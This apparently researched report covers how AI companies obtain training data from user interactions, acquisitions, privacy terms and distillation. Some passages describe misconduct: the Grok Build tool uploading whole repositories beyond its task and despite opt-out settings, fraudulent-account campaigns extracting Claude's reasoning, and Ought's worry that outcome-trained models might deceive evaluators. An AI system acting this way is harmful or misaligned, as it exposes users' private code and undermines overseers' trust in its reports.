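In April 2026, three months before Grok 4.5 appeared, SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their joint work. Filings examined by onyxdigital show that the two companies signed a computing agreement at the same time, under which SpaceX would provide Cursor with processors and they would work together on existing models, including Grok, and on new ones. Cursor needed computing power to train its own models from scratch, and SpaceX had plenty. onyxdigital infers that SpaceX wanted Cursor's data in return. Cursor's engineers, customers and popular product must also have attracted it.

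Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete. SpaceX had by then trained Grok 4.5 on Cursor's data, so anyone who waited for the change of ownership before reconsidering their settings was too late to affect that training.

A sale also affects the records a company has already stored. In June, Penn (2026) pointed out in *Warning* that both companies' privacy policies allow user data to pass to a buyer in a business transfer without new consent. Penn, who is not a lawyer, advised individual users with confidential material in Cursor to ask for its deletion before the sale. Deletion prevents later training on the records but does not undo any change that earlier training on them made to a model's weights.

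Cursor extended Privacy Mode to at least one product under the new brand, Grok Bot. In the Cursor forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, the user yu-iskw asked whether xAI's looser terms covered people who used Grok Bot through Cursor. The reply was that their Cursor settings applied, and that with Privacy Mode on, neither Cursor nor xAI would train on their data. Grok Bot was largely Cursor's work. In *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as SpaceX Acquisition Nears*, Kay described it in August as the company's upcoming general-purpose agent, code-named "Sand" internally.

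The development of Grok Bot raised doubts inside Cursor about where data was going. In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that engineers had discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the agent's launch in August, when SpaceX had not yet completed the purchase. The investigation shows that Cursor's staff thought confidential data could have reached SpaceX, but it does not establish that SpaceX received such data or trained on it. The problem came up after the supplementary training that Musk had described in May.

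In July, a researcher found that SpaceXAI's own coding assistant, Grok Build, was sending users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage, apparently far more than it needed to answer their requests. SpaceXAI promised to delete the uploads, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" on 30 November, and that Cursor kept its agent scaffold. The July uploads came from the earlier product, not from Cursor.

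### OpenAI's models in a competitor's editor

Cursor also lets programmers use models from other companies, including OpenAI, which had worked with Cursor for nearly four years when SpaceX took it over. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI could withdraw because its contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of control.

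IDC (2026) sees the dispute as evidence that distillation has become a major competitive risk for AI companies. SpaceX now owned both Grok and an editor through which programmers received large amounts of code from OpenAI's models. SpaceX could in principle have trained Grok on that code. IDC notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

Stopping direct supply would not have removed the risk entirely. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access key. But under Cursor's data policy, requests made with a user's own key still pass through Cursor's servers, where the final prompt is assembled. Some of the work done by OpenAI's models would therefore still have gone through SpaceX's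 systems after OpenAI ended its contract with SpaceX.

In November, OpenAI extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. Its models, including GPT-6 Astra, would remain in the renamed editor, with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs. Constantin reports that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams. This suggests that software, as well as the contract, provides some of the protection, but the announcement didn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge how well it works.

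OpenAI had leverage to negotiate because many of the editor's customers wanted its models. The builder of a small tool has no such leverage over the companies that handle its traces, but it can ask for the same kind of clause, with a right to leave if the company is acquired. It would also need the right to have its stored records deleted, since leaving only stops the company from receiving new ones.

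## GitHub Copilot and the terms that decide whose data is used

Few users can negotiate over their data as OpenAI did with SpaceX, so whether their traces become training data usually depends on the company's standard terms and an account setting. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, changed those terms for its coding assistant, Copilot, in 2026. It announced that from 24 April it would train AI models on data from people with Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out.

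### What GitHub may use

The data includes the programmer's prompts, the code around the cursor, the comments and documentation they write, the suggestions they accept or change, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub may also collect file names, the structure of a repository (a project's files and their history) and how the programmer moves around it. People who had already refused to let GitHub use this data for product improvement stayed opted out.

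GitHub doesn't train on data from Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise, or from repositories that an enterprise owns. If a programmer corrects a faulty suggestion while using a personal Pro plan, GitHub could train on that correction, but it could not train on the same correction made under an employer's Business plan.

GitHub also excludes private repositories "at rest" from training, meaning code stored on its servers that Copilot is not processing. If a programmer on a Pro plan asks Copilot to fix a bug in a private repository of 400 files, and Copilot processes code from six of them, GitHub may train on that code but not on the other 394 files. Over several months of ordinary work, however, Copilot might process most of the repository.

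GitHub may share the data with its corporate affiliates, including Microsoft. In its announcement, GitHub promised not to share the data with outside AI model providers, but the promise in its terms is narrower. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* says GitHub will not give inputs or outputs to such providers "for their own independent training", which still allows a provider to receive a prompt in order to answer it. Microsoft may use the data to develop its own AI, although a user's opt-out is supposed to apply there too. Because Microsoft also trains general-purpose models, data from a coding assistant could improve models used for quite different jobs.

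Opting out stops only future collection, so a user who wants GitHub to delete earlier records has to request that separately. Some institutions do not leave the choice to individuals. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans with the university's code unless they have disabled training and obtained written approval.

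### Training on employees' work

GitHub justified the change by citing its results with data from Microsoft employees. It had built its first Copilot models from public data and hand-written code samples, and had added the employees' data over the past year. It reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages.

GitHub published no figures for the increase, and its announcement doesn't give the number of employees, the languages or the model used for comparison. It's also unclear whether acceptance rose among outside users or only among people who work like those in the training data. A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better code, since Cursor's Tab model raised its rate partly by making fewer suggestions. GitHub's result is some evidence that interaction data improves a coding assistant, but it isn't evidence about other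 subjects.

GitHub expects that data from a wider range of people will help Copilot with a wider range of work. This is plausible, given Jin and colleagues' finding that training on conversations from many people works better than training on the same amount from a few. But Microsoft's programmers are already a large and varied group, so the extra benefit could be smaller than in that experiment.

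An AI company with thousands of programmers can record them at work, and GitHub planned to use its own employees' data as well. A programmer who opts out is therefore withholding data the company can get elsewhere. AI companies do not employ thousands of physiotherapists or trial lawyers, so opting out probably matters more in those fields.

### Terms at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic made a similar change eight months before GitHub. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to let it train on their new chats and coding sessions, and on old ones they resumed. Existing users had to accept or decline by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. According to Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, Anthropic could train on the data unless users opted out.

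The change did not apply to Anthropic's business, government and education plans, or to the API. Whether it applies to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depends on the account. The table compares Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's and Google's as of late 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users' chats | Used for training unless the user opts out | Used for training unless the user opts out | Used for training unless the user turns off saved activity |
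| Business plans and API | No training by default | No training by default | No training by default, except on the free version of the API |
| How long individual users' chats are kept | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default, up to three years if a person has reviewed them, 72 hours if saved activity is off |
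| What an opt-out may not cover | Feedback, and chats flagged for safety review | Conversations in which the user rated a reply | Feedback |

The exception for feedback is easy to trigger by accident. If the physiotherapist who found the six-week error had been using an ordinary chatbot with training switched off, pressing thumbs-down on the wrong summary could have made that conversation available for training. ConductAtlas reads Anthropic's privacy policy of January 2026 as permitting training on submitted feedback and on conversations flagged for safety review, whatever the user's setting. The safety-review exception probably affects some specialists more than others, since a biologist's questions about a pathogen are more likely to be flagged than most questions. Anthropic promises that future training will not use conversations the user has deleted.

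For the builder of a small tool, the API line is the most important in the table. If the charity pays for API access to a model, the developer will not train on questions from the charity's users by default, but Google might if the charity uses its free API. The developer's promise doesn't bind the charity, which could train on the records itself or pass them to someone else. Users of a tool therefore depend on both the tool builder's terms and the model developer's, and may have read only one of them.

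AI companies have changed their defaults on training with user data in both directions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on prompts that users submitted while experimenting with its API, but in March 2023 it stopped training on API data unless customers opted in. Anthropic and GitHub later moved towards training on individual users' data. A builder who chooses a supplier for its current terms needs to keep checking them.

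### How much an opt-out withholds

Companies seldom publish how many people opt out. GitHub described the choice to users in detail but didn't report how many had opted out. Cursor, an exception, has said that more than half of its users have Privacy Mode on. That share may not be typical, because employers can have reasons to require the setting that don't apply to individuals.

Even a high opt-out rate might leave a large company with plenty of data. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts from users. If a million people used a tool and 90% opted out, one prompt from each of the remaining 100,000 would give the company more than three times as many. But opt-outs change whose work the data represents. If only 200 people use a tool for reading clinical trials and 180 of them opt out, the developer may have too few examples to learn much about that work.

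### What Grok Build uploaded

A setting that controls training may not control what leaves the user's computer. For example, SpaceXAI's original Grok Build tool, whose name Cursor later took over, uploaded repositories. cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, recorded the tool's network traffic by routing it through a program that could decrypt it.

cereblab planted a file with a unique marker in a repository, then told Grok Build to reply "OK" and not to open any files. The tool uploaded the whole repository. When cereblab reconstructed it from the captured traffic, the unopened file was there with its marker, along with the project's full history. A second repository gave the same result. In a test with 12 GB of random files, the tool sent 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GiB to storage before cereblab stopped the recording. The model could not have needed that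 data for its answers, because the upload went through a separate channel.

Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the upload. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the Git history could include passwords and keys that a programmer had deleted from the current files long before. SpaceXAI had advertised that a session transmitted nothing from the user's codebase, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*.

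On 13 July the same version of the tool stopped uploading repositories because SpaceXAI had changed a setting on its servers. In a reply quoted by Willison (2026) in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, the company said it had kept data by default during the early beta and had respected the choice of users who disabled uploads. It switched off default retention and published the tool's code, in which Willison found remnants of the upload code that appeared to be disabled. SpaceXAI also offered a privacy command, but cereblab tested it and found that it controlled how long the company kept data and did not stop the tool from sending it.

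The Hacker News notes that SpaceXAI had not explained why the tool uploaded full repositories, how long it had kept them or how many people were affected. According to cereblab, the tests prove that the files were sent and stored, but not that they were used for training. Grok Build's users could see what the tool sent by watching their own connection, but they had no comparable way to check what SpaceXAI did with the files afterwards or whether it deleted them as promised.

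cereblab saw no repository uploads from two competing tools, Claude Code and Codex. The Stochastic Parrot, a site run by AI models, reports in *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) that no planted marker left the computer in nine runs of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Those runs used one prompt on one machine, and a company can change a tool's behaviour from its servers at any time, as SpaceXAI did.

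### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

In September 2026 a biologist asked whether a model had learned from unpublished research that his team had shared with it. This is much harder to check than whether data was uploaded. Anthropic had announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude agents found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an unusual repeating pattern in DNA.

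Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them down to 20 candidates for people to read about. One stood out because a long series of evenly spaced repeats lay near the enzyme's gene, in viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

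Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had already found it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and by September 2026 his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this, but it regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used that information to train later models.

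According to Recul, Mestre later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding", but that he could not show Anthropic had taken his work and was not accusing it of doing so deliberately. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic had suggested. He is giving up Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

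According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said in its denial that it was not aware of any previously published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts.

The first part does not contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. The third part rules out the simplest form of copying, in which a biologist at Anthropic reads a rival's chats. It carries some weight because Anthropic says one team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory experiments.

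Only the second part concerns training, and its scope is uncertain because the quoted words don't name a version of Claude. If they cover every version, Anthropic had not yet trained any model on consumers' chats a year after it began asking for permission to do so. If they cover only the model that ran the search, other versions may have been trained on such chats. "Transcripts" may also be narrower than "data from users", since a developer can train on lessons or exercises derived from conversations without using the conversations. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this with Mestre's work.

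The similarity of the findings is weak evidence of a leak, because Claude had other ways to reach the result. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, anyone could find the repeats in the DNA database, and the agents were looking for odd features near enzymes of this type. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many researchers knew about these systems. Anthropic's technical report describes a first phase, the search, which ran without human intervention, and a second in which the scientists directed the analysis.

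The terms offer a research team limited protection, whatever the truth about this discovery. If one member discusses a shared finding through a personal account with training switched on, that setting also covers colleagues' unpublished work in the conversation. GitHub avoids a similar problem for company code by excluding enterprise-owned repositories, but a chatbot provider has no comparable way to identify whose findings a user has pasted in.

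### Testing for training use

Planted markers like cereblab's could also test whether a developer trains on conversations. Suppose a group of volunteers makes up 40 drugs and gives each a random six-digit code. They discuss 20 of the drugs from accounts with training switched on and the other 20 from accounts with it off. They make sure the chatbot repeats the codes, since many training methods train the model only on its replies. When the next model comes out, they ask it for the codes with web search disabled. The chance of guessing any one code is one in a million. If the model gave several codes from the first set correctly and none from the second, that would be good evidence that the developer trains on conversations and respects the opt-out.

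If the model knew none of the codes from either set, the volunteers would have learned very little. Anthropic and GitHub both filter sensitive data, and their filters might also remove strange codes. A developer could also discard repetitive conversations, or use them in a way that teaches the model a habit, such as checking follow-up periods, but not the details.

Mestre's team happened to use a nickname, "jumbotrons", that could serve as a marker. If a version of Claude from before the dispute connected the word with enzymes in viruses without searching the web, it must have learned the nickname somewhere. That would not prove the team's chats were the source, because the nickname could also have come from biologists' talks or conversations that ended up online. An independent auditor could do a better check by searching Anthropic's training data for passages from Mestre's drafts. Finding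 them would show that Claude had been trained on the work, but not that the agents needed it to notice the repeats.

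## Conversations and outputs that train other companies' models

A company's terms cover what it does with its users' conversations, but they do little to stop another developer from training on copies that end up elsewhere. In early 2023, people were posting their ChatGPT conversations on a website called ShareGPT. Four months after ChatGPT's release, researchers used those posts to train a competing chatbot.

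### Vicuna and the imitation debate

The Vicuna Team (2023), a group from several universities, collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on them to reproduce ChatGPT's replies. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. The team did not need to get data from OpenAI because ChatGPT's users had already published the conversations.

To evaluate Vicuna, the team asked it and other chatbots 80 questions. GPT-4 then compared two chatbots' answers at a time and scored each out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total and ChatGPT 693, so the team said Vicuna had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. But Vicuna scored 704 on the same questions when GPT-4 compared it with Alpaca, a weaker model, so its score depended on which model it was compared with. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and warned that GPT-4 was a poor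 judge of mathematics and code and that Vicuna was bad at mathematics and reasoning.

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such results were misleading. They trained LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations and other public collections of ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of their best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the model was no better than LLaMA without this training, and sometimes worse. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

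| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

The crowdworkers had mostly noticed style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did too 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time afterward. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview and a list, as ChatGPT had, but the explanation was completely wrong.

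Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning only helps it use what it already knows. Using a larger LLaMA model improved the results much more than adding ChatGPT data did. But their own results show that the conclusion is weaker for narrow tasks. Training on one such task closed more than a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and over half for the larger one. Even in 2023, a competitor that wanted a single skill could have learned a good deal from a specialised tool's outputs.

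### Answers and reasoning traces

Reasoning models made outputs much more useful for training. In one competition problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to find how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win, and the answer is 809. A model that trains on that number learns the answer to one problem.

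A reasoning trace shows how to find the answer. The model works through small stacks and finds that the player to move loses with 2, 5, 7, 10 or 12 tokens. It identifies these as the multiples of five and the numbers two above a multiple of five, then counts 404 of the first kind and 405 of the second. A student model that imitates many such traces can learn to try small cases, look for a pattern and check it. ChatGPT's conversations in 2023 contained some explanations, but few records of a long search for a solution.

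This problem and its solution come from *s1*, in which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how few traces a model needs. They sent about 59,000 questions to a Google Gemini model that showed its reasoning, and kept 1,000 difficult and varied ones. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on the 1,000 traces took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They also tried "budget forcing", in which a program stops the model from finishing and adds the word "Wait", so it keeps reasoning and often corrects itself. Scores are percentages, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

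| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After training on 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| With budget forcing as well | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The Gemini model scored 60.0% on AIME 2024. That test has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% means seven more correct answers, but scores rose on all three tests. An automatic grader judged that only 53.6% of the training traces reached the right answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the reasoning process.

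The choice of teacher model had a large effect on the score. A week after releasing the model, the researchers repeated the training with the same 1,000 questions but used reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Without budget forcing, the score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, built a set of 1.2 million examples, most of them in mathematics. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, generated the reasoning traces, and the student model trained on them was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student scored 53% on AIME 2025, 52% on a programming test and 54% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 38%, 35% and 33% on the same tests. The two students started from different versions of Qwen, which may account for part of the difference.

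More than 1,000 smaller experiments guided the choice of data. Removing answers that looked wrong did not help significantly, which fits the result from *s1*. QwQ was also a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored 8 to 23 points higher on several tests. A developer therefore does not need outputs from the strongest model. Both teachers have open weights, so anyone can run them and collect traces without an account that a company could close.

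These gains are compatible with Gudibande and colleagues' findings. Qwen2.5 was a much stronger starting point than LLaMA, and Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that it had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the experiment, and researchers make a similar argument about reinforcement learning. Even so, a developer with a good open model and someone else's traces could now get a competitive reasoning model for very little money.

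*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compares reasoning that a model wrote while solving a problem with explanations it wrote after seeing the correct answer, using both to train a student model. The student improved when the correct answer was used to repair or replace failed attempts, but got worse when trained only on such explanations. This is probably because a model that knows the answer leaves out the search for it, which the student will need.

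Training on answers without reasoning can also weaken a model that already reasons. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies how reasoning models lose their explicit reasoning during fine-tuning. For one comparison, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to supply the missing reasoning for 2,674 questions and answers, and got a usable explanation for 90% of them. According to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), student models often copy a teacher's needlessly long reasoning along with its skill.

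### Distillation between competitors

Companies rarely admit to training on a competitor's outputs, but Elon Musk did so on 30 April 2026 while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. TechRound, citing The New York Times, reports that an OpenAI lawyer asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that AI companies generally distil one another, and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models. He later said that using other AIs to "validate" one's own was standard practice.

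"Partly" could mean anything from a few thousand examples to a large share of the fine-tuning data, and validating a model may only mean checking its answers. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) still called the admission perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far. Four months later, OpenAI cited Musk's testimony when it moved to withdraw its models from Cursor.

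Anthropic had made a much larger accusation in February, when its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, all three wanted Claude's abilities in coding, tool use and working as an agent. In some exchanges, Claude was asked to write out reasoning, and in others to grade answers so that its judgements could serve as a reward in RL.

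Even the smallest of these totals is 150 times the number of examples in *s1*, so the alleged campaigns were large enough to matter. Anthropic says that the apparently rapid progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it published no comparison of a model trained with Claude's outputs and one trained without them. It also competes with the companies it accused, and uses the report to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* describes further accusations in the autumn, and notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

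Anthropic's report includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. Alibaba had not responded when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to protect its monopoly. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms, which a general defence of distillation does not address.

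According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted that progress would be slower as a result. If the report is right, the company's leadership believed that distillation saves time, but the decision does not show how much.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic did not say which of Moonshot's models it thinks Claude's outputs helped to train. If Kimi K2.5 was among them, something Claude learned may have reached Cursor's users through Composer 2.

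### What the defences cost

Developers can hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or show only a summary. This only partly protects the reasoning, which is the most useful part of the output. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models trained to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and, where available, a summary. Student models learned more from the reconstructions than from answers and summaries alone in mathematics, science and coding. This is compatible with the finding that after-the-fact explanations make poor training data, because the reconstructions came from models specially trained to write them and the researchers compared them with different alternatives.

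Hiding a model's reasoning makes its mistakes harder for users to trace. If the charity's medical assistant reports a six-week result as a one-year result, the full trace might show that the model read the wrong row of a table, but a summary might leave this out. Hiding reasoning also hinders researchers. *s1* and *OpenThoughts* both depended on models that displayed their reasoning, and Muennighoff and colleagues complain that the secrecy around reasoning models holds back research.

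Contracts are another defence. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models, although the legality of distillation remains unsettled, according to *Musk Acknowledges xAI Used OpenAI Outputs to Train Grok in Federal Testimony*, a summary of press reports by Particle.news. Such terms are hard to enforce against people who hide their identity, but careful researchers obey them. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies in their WildChat data for this reason, although doing so somewhat weakened their experiment.

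Account checks also affect some legitimate users. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It also looks for large numbers of repetitive requests, including ones that draw out reasoning for use as training data. The charity's requests could fit this pattern if it ran one prompt over tens of thousands of abstracts. Anthropic is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues judged that existing methods of this kind sacrificed too much to be practical.

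None of these checks applies to someone who gets conversations from a third party. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying such conversations as much harder to stop than collecting them directly. Such purchases are the commercial version of what happened with ShareGPT. A company whose tool runs on another developer's model has both its users' questions and the model's answers. If it sells them, the buyer doesn't need an account with the developer.

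### From public answers to private transcripts

Some conversations spread further than their authors expected, but a lot of knowledge that programmers used to publish now stays private. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, anyone could read an exchange about a bug, and any AI developer could train a model on it. *OpenThoughts* drew questions from two related sites, one for physics and one for programming puzzles. A programmer who asks a coding agent about the same bug leaves the record with the company that runs the agent.

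Vincent and Pham (2026), in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, call this a "quasi-enclosure". They cite figures showing that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about 78% in the year to late 2025. They think people are still producing knowledge. Coding agents help people fix more bugs, and an agent's transcript, with its commands and test results, can be richer than a forum post. But who can use the record has changed, because the help programmers give one another now passes through the weights of a model that a private company controls.

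Vincent and Pham argue that the public gets much of the value back for now, because AI companies offer free or cheap access. But a company could raise its prices or sell only to employers who want to replace their staff. A public archive carries less of that risk, since people can keep copies. Vincent and Pham's proposals include rules that let users export their transcripts and ways for users to share them publicly.

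The fall in questions does not measure how much knowledge the public has lost, since many of the missing questions may have been easy or already answered. But the move from Stack Overflow to coding agents gives companies with popular agents an advantage that is difficult to copy. Unlike a Stack Overflow thread, which anyone could have trained on, a transcript can be used for training only by the company that holds it and anyone who gets it from that company or the user.

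A builder who wants to avoid speeding up general AI faces a tradeoff in publishing a tool's transcripts. Doing so would weaken the large companies' advantage and help academic researchers, but it would also give every developer of general-purpose models the same training data. ShareGPT's users published ChatGPT's outputs, probably without realizing they were making this tradeoff.

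## Tools built to help without speeding up general AI

The tradeoff over transcripts also applies to a tool's prompts, its scaffold and the questions its builder tests it on. Ought, a small machine-learning lab, wanted to strengthen some AI abilities more than others, so it faced this tradeoff with Elicit, an assistant for reviewing scientific literature.

### Ought and Elicit

In *The plan for Elicit*, Ought expected AI to increase the world's capacity for thinking in any case, and hoped to influence how that capacity was used. It wanted AI to help more with qualitative research, long-term forecasting and planning than with persuasion, holding people's attention or military robotics.

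One obstacle is training data. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that models are much easier to train on tasks that produce quick results. A developer soon finds out whether a video kept someone watching, but would have to wait decades to learn whether a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects was right. If developers train only on outcomes, AI will probably become good at holding attention long before it becomes good at long-term forecasting.

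Ought proposed supervising the process instead. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. An assistant could clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the unsuitable ones and summarise the rest. A person can demonstrate or correct each step without knowing the final answer. Elicit's literature review combined about ten such subtasks.

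Ought also thought this would be safer. A model trained on outcomes learns to do whatever scores well, and a very capable one might score well by deceiving the people who evaluate it. Ought hoped to avoid this by giving every component a role that people understand and training it only for that role. But Ought saw that once a chain of steps works, a developer can nearly always improve it on any single measure by training all the steps together on the final result, and the steps then stop having separate meanings. OPPO's researchers later did something similar when they trained one model to play every role in a multi-agent scaffold and rewarded it for correct final answers.

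Besides prompting models, Ought fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer a researcher's question in one sentence, based on a paper's abstract. The first fine-tuned version gave more relevant answers than prompting did but made up more information. Ought needed a series of better datasets to bring misrepresentations down to about 10%, which it still considered unacceptable. It also planned to collect demonstrations from Elicit's users, especially on tasks that contractors could not judge. At the time, OpenAI could still train on API data by default, so Elicit's early traces could in principle have been used to train OpenAI's general-purpose models, but there is no evidence that they were.

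In *AMA Ought*, a public question session in August 2022, Ought said it wanted others to adopt its approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe". A questioner objected that high-quality reasoning is nearly the most general ability anyone could aim for, and would also help someone plan military robots. Ought replied that a tool usually works best for the purpose it was made for, and that Ought could monitor and restrict misuse. This is a reasonable answer about people misusing Elicit, but it does not address model developers who copy the method.

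### Process supervision at OpenAI

A year after Ought made its argument, OpenAI researchers showed that supervising the process could improve results in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and trained two reward models to pick the best one. They trained one only on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the other on human labels that marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, up to the first mistake.

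The second reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the results. A solution with six steps at 0.95 scores about 0.74. If five steps score 0.98 but one scores 0.10, the solution scores only 0.09, so a single doubtful step is enough to give it a low score. With this method, the system solved 78.2% of a sample of competition-style problems, compared with about 72% when it chose solutions by predicted outcome. On recent science and maths exams, the two methods scored 72.9% and 63.8% respectively.

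Ought's influence on this work is only partly documented. Lightman and colleagues cite Stuhlmüller and Byun, who wrote Ought's argument, for the claim that process supervision is inherently safer. Their method follows a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, which compared the two kinds of supervision on school maths problems. Ought had thanked Jonathan Uesato and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for discussions. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, who also wrote about the idea, said he got it mainly from Christiano. Ought was one of several groups exchanging the idea, and none of this shows that its essay or Elicit prompted OpenAI's experiment.

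A method proposed for safety also made a model more capable, which matters to anyone trying to avoid speeding up general AI. Lightman and colleagues welcomed this as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that developers would be more likely to adopt the safer method because it also improved performance. They released their 800,000 step labels publicly.

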